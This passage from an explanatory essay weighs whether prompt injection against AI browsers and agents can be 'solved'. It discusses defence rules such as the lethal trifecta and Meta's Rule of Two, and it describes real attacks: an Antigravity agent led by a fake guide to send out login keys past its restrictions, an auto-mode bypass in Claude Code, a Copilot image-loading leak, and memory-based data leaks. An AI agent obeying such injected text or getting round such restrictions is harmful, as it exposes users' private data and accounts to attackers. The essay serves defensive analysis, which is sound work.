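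However, separate channels would not be enough for a browsing agent, because it has to follow some of the instructions it finds on web pages. For example, it may have to enter a date in the format a form requires, or confirm an email address before continuing. In Nolan (2025), *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, security researcher Charlie Eriksen says one could even call the problem "a feature, not a bug".

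An agent can learn from a label that a sentence came from the page, but not whether following it would serve the user. A new architecture could probably stop crude attacks, such as a review containing an instruction to forward emails. It would help less against an instruction that looks like part of the task, and hardly at all against false information.

### Acting with the user's authority

Browser makers can limit an agent to some of the actions its user can take. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

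David C recommends a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a guest review, an agent could do only what the reviewer could do, so it could not open the traveller's mailbox. An injection in the review might still work, but it would give the reviewer no new privileges.

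But people often want an agent to read a stranger's text and then do something the stranger could not do. A user might ask it to compare hotel reviews, then book the best hotel and pay with the user's card. The premise about authority therefore describes a choice by browser makers, who could withdraw much of that authority by giving up some of the product's most useful functions. David C accepts that trade-off, writing that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

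### Retrying and adapting

Criminals cannot retry forever, because the browser's maker may patch a weakness before they find a reliable attack. David C recommends monitoring failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and their early failures could reveal them.

A defence can also be strong enough without being unbreakable. Much of cryptography is secure only because breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues accept this kind of security, but they do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors could defeat it in 24 hours. They got past all 12 defences they examined, so none of them met the cryptographic standard.

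An attacker can practise on their own copy of a browser, unseen by the victim's security team, and then send the finished attack to thousands of people. Higher costs would still discourage some attackers. OpenAI expects attacks to continue, and its stated goal is to make them "increasingly difficult and costly".

### What "solved" could mean

#### No successful attack

The Decoder based its headline on the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded. According to the article, this held only in auto mode, with both of Anthropic's classifiers on. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. Even if all 129 scenarios were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. OpenAI's prediction covered all future attacks, so one test in which no attack succeeded does not contradict it.

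Within weeks, an attack on the same safeguards appeared in a different product. Willison (2026) reported on 27 August that Rehberger had bypassed auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in about 80% of attempts. The agent unpacked a downloaded archive and then ran code that loaded a malicious file from it. In a few runs, the agent detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

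Three days later, Willison accepted a reader's correction that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the agent had been misled by its surroundings and had not followed any hostile instructions from the website. Rehberger's attack therefore shows that an agent could resist every injection and still run an attacker's code, but it doesn't disprove the claim that Opus 5 resists them.

#### A guarantee for one class of attack

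SQL injection is solved in a narrower sense. Parameterised queries prevent it however cleverly the attacker writes the input, but they do not stop a visitor from entering a false name.

Some agent designs offer a similar guarantee. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Before reading the calendar, the assistant commits to a plan to read today's entries and email the boss's address. Ordinary code then runs only that plan, so a hostile calendar entry cannot add an action or a recipient, though it can still change what the email says.

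This kind of guarantee does not depend on how many attacks a tester has tried. But anyone who calls a problem solved on the basis of this guarantee has to say which attacks it covers, and users may care just as much about the attacks it doesn't cover.

#### Fewer losses than from human error

Anthropic made a claim of this kind in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. In the experiment where human testers refused few of the dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of them. It blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that it had allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

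Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic joked that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta", Willison's name for a dangerous combination of abilities. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection of his blog posts, Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything. But he notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test, used tasks that left the extent of the agent's permission unclear. It found that auto mode missed considerably more than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real use, particularly because it did not monitor changes to files.

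Beating the average human reviewer is also a low standard, and an average error rate doesn't show whether errors happen together. People make different mistakes at different times, whereas an attack that deceives one copy of an agent will probably deceive many others. A browser could therefore make fewer errors than its users and still expose them all to the same attack on the same day.

Even so, this is the most achievable meaning of "solved", and the four premises do not rule it out. People still use email and bank cards although fraud has never stopped. OpenAI hopes users will eventually trust its agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague", and such colleagues are sometimes deceived too. However, Anthropic's figures come from coding and do not measure how much money or data people and agents lose when they browse. Anthropic says auto mode "does not eliminate risk"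 and recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

### Rules that assume the model will fail

If some injections will work, designers can limit the harm by never giving one agent every ability an attacker needs. Three well-known proposals do this, but each forbids something people would reasonably ask an agent to do.

#### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users to entirely avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the user's data and send it out. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because that rate is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

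This would prevent an agent from answering a supplier's email with a delivery date from the user's calendar, because the email is untrusted, the calendar is private, and the reply goes to an outsider.

Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting network requests that could carry data to an attacker. It does not stop hostile text from reaching the model or making an answer wrong. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it was meant for people at higher risk, not for everyone, because it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined data thief.

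#### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only data theft. As Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledged, an injection can also make an agent do damage without sending anything to an attacker. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) includes this danger. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
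- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

Suppose a user goes to lunch and leaves an agent to delete old newsletters. If the agent can delete emails but not send them, it complies with the trifecta rule because no data can leave. But the Rule of Two forbids it to work unsupervised, because it reads emails from strangers, has access to a private mailbox and can change what is there. Instructions hidden in a newsletter might make it delete an important message.

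Meta applies the rule to a travel assistant that searches the web and has the user's private information. The assistant must ask before making any reservation or payment, including booking the Lisbon hotel, and it may open only web addresses that trusted sources have returned.

Willison liked the proposal but later objected that an agent with both untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. For example, a hijacked agent in a clean browser could submit a false complaint through a public form. Meta does not present its rule as complete protection. It warns that a user may approve a harmful action without reading the confirmation prompt, and that the rule does not prevent less severe results such as misinformation in an answer.

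#### Design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set the stricter condition that untrusted text, once an agent has taken it in, must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Their six patterns for achieving this range from limiting the agent to a few prepared actions to fixing its plan before it reads any untrusted text.

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" argues that a general-purpose agent is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommends building agents for specific applications instead. That recommendation is a poor fit for AI browsers. OpenAI, for example, called the agent mode in its Atlas browser one of the most general-purpose agent features it had released.

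The condition rules out tasks in which a stranger's text legitimately determines what the agent should do. For example, a user might ask an agent to register them for a conference by following the organiser's email. If the instructions are to download a form, fill it in and upload it to another site, the agent cannot plan those steps without reading the email. But if the agent chooses its steps after reading an email, an attacker could use a hostile email to control them.

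How much usefulness an agent loses to these protections depends on its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect most uses of an email assistant to still work under a fixed plan, because the sequence of actions seldom needs to depend on an email's contents. A coding agent would lose more, because in the safest design they consider, it never reads outside documentation or examples, only a strictly formatted list of the functions that the outside code provides.

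### How delayed triggers get around a session rule

Meta's rule applies to what an agent can do within a single session, and a new session starts with a fresh context window. A delayed-trigger attack can therefore spread the three properties over two sessions.

In the earlier example, a hotel page plants a hostile note on Monday. If the agent is using a clean browser, it reads strangers' text and can communicate with outside sites but has no private data, so it complies with the rule. On Thursday, the agent loads the note while emailing an itinerary from the user's mailbox. It now has private data and can communicate, but it opens no web page, so this session also appears to comply.

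If designers check only what each session reads from outside, a delayed trigger defeats the rule. To prevent this, they would have to treat a memory as untrusted input whenever any part of it came from an untrusted source. One of Meta's own examples, an internal coding agent, does something similar by filtering everything that enters its context window according to who wrote it. Applying this to memory requires the software to record each note's source, as the provenance gate does.

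Without such records, the cautious choice is to treat every memory as untrusted. An agent that loaded its memory automatically would then need supervision whenever it handled private data and could also send or change something. Most of the work people want a personal agent to do would meet both conditions.

Private data can also carry over between sessions. An agent might save a detail from the user's email on Monday and still have it on Thursday while browsing the open web, where a hostile page could contain instructions to reveal it. A fresh context window does not prevent this if the software loads the saved detail into it.

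The other two proposals are less exposed to this problem. Willison's warning covers everything an agent can do, so a dangerous combination of abilities remains dangerous when it is split across sessions connected by memory. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explicitly require that the output of an agent that has read untrusted text should not manipulate the agent's later behaviour, and a note in memory is one such output.

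### Coding agents, email assistants and agents with memory

The premises about the single stream and persistent attackers hold for any agent that uses a current language model. The other two depend on what the agent does. Browsers are an extreme case because anyone can publish a web page, and one browser may be logged in to the user's bank, email and work accounts. The loss of separation between origins is also mainly a browser problem.

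**Coding agents** can sometimes avoid strangers' text by working only on a company's own code, but many also read documentation and install software from the web. In November 2025, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack, described in Willison's collection, on Google's coding tool Antigravity. A web page posing as a technical guide got the agent to gather code and login keys from the user's workspace and send them out through its built-in browser. Two of Antigravity's restrictions failed to stop this. The agent was not supposed to open the file with the keys, but it found another command that could read it. The browser could visit only approved sites, but the default list included one that lets anyone record incoming requests.

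**Email assistants** are less able to avoid text from strangers, because anyone who knows the user's address can send a message. An attacker can also choose the victim instead of waiting for someone to visit a page. A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which Willison described in May 2026, shows how hard it is to tell which actions are safe. The agent could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, apparently because no outsider would receive them. But the messages could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened such a message, loading the image could send data to an attacker, including download links for the user's files.

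**Agents with memory** may hold private data even when they have no access to the user's accounts. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had got Claude's ordinary chat assistant to reveal a user's name, home city and employer, remembered from earlier conversations. Anthropic had tried to prevent such leaks by restricting which web addresses the assistant could open, but it could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul's site extracted the information through the assistant's choice of links. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and removed the assistant's ability to follow those links.

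Paul's attack used hostile text on a web page to target data stored in memory. Rehberger's earlier attack on ChatGPT stored the hostile instruction in memory and targeted private data that the user supplied in later conversations. A coding agent or email assistant that keeps memories can be vulnerable to both kinds of attack, even in a session where it never visits a web page.
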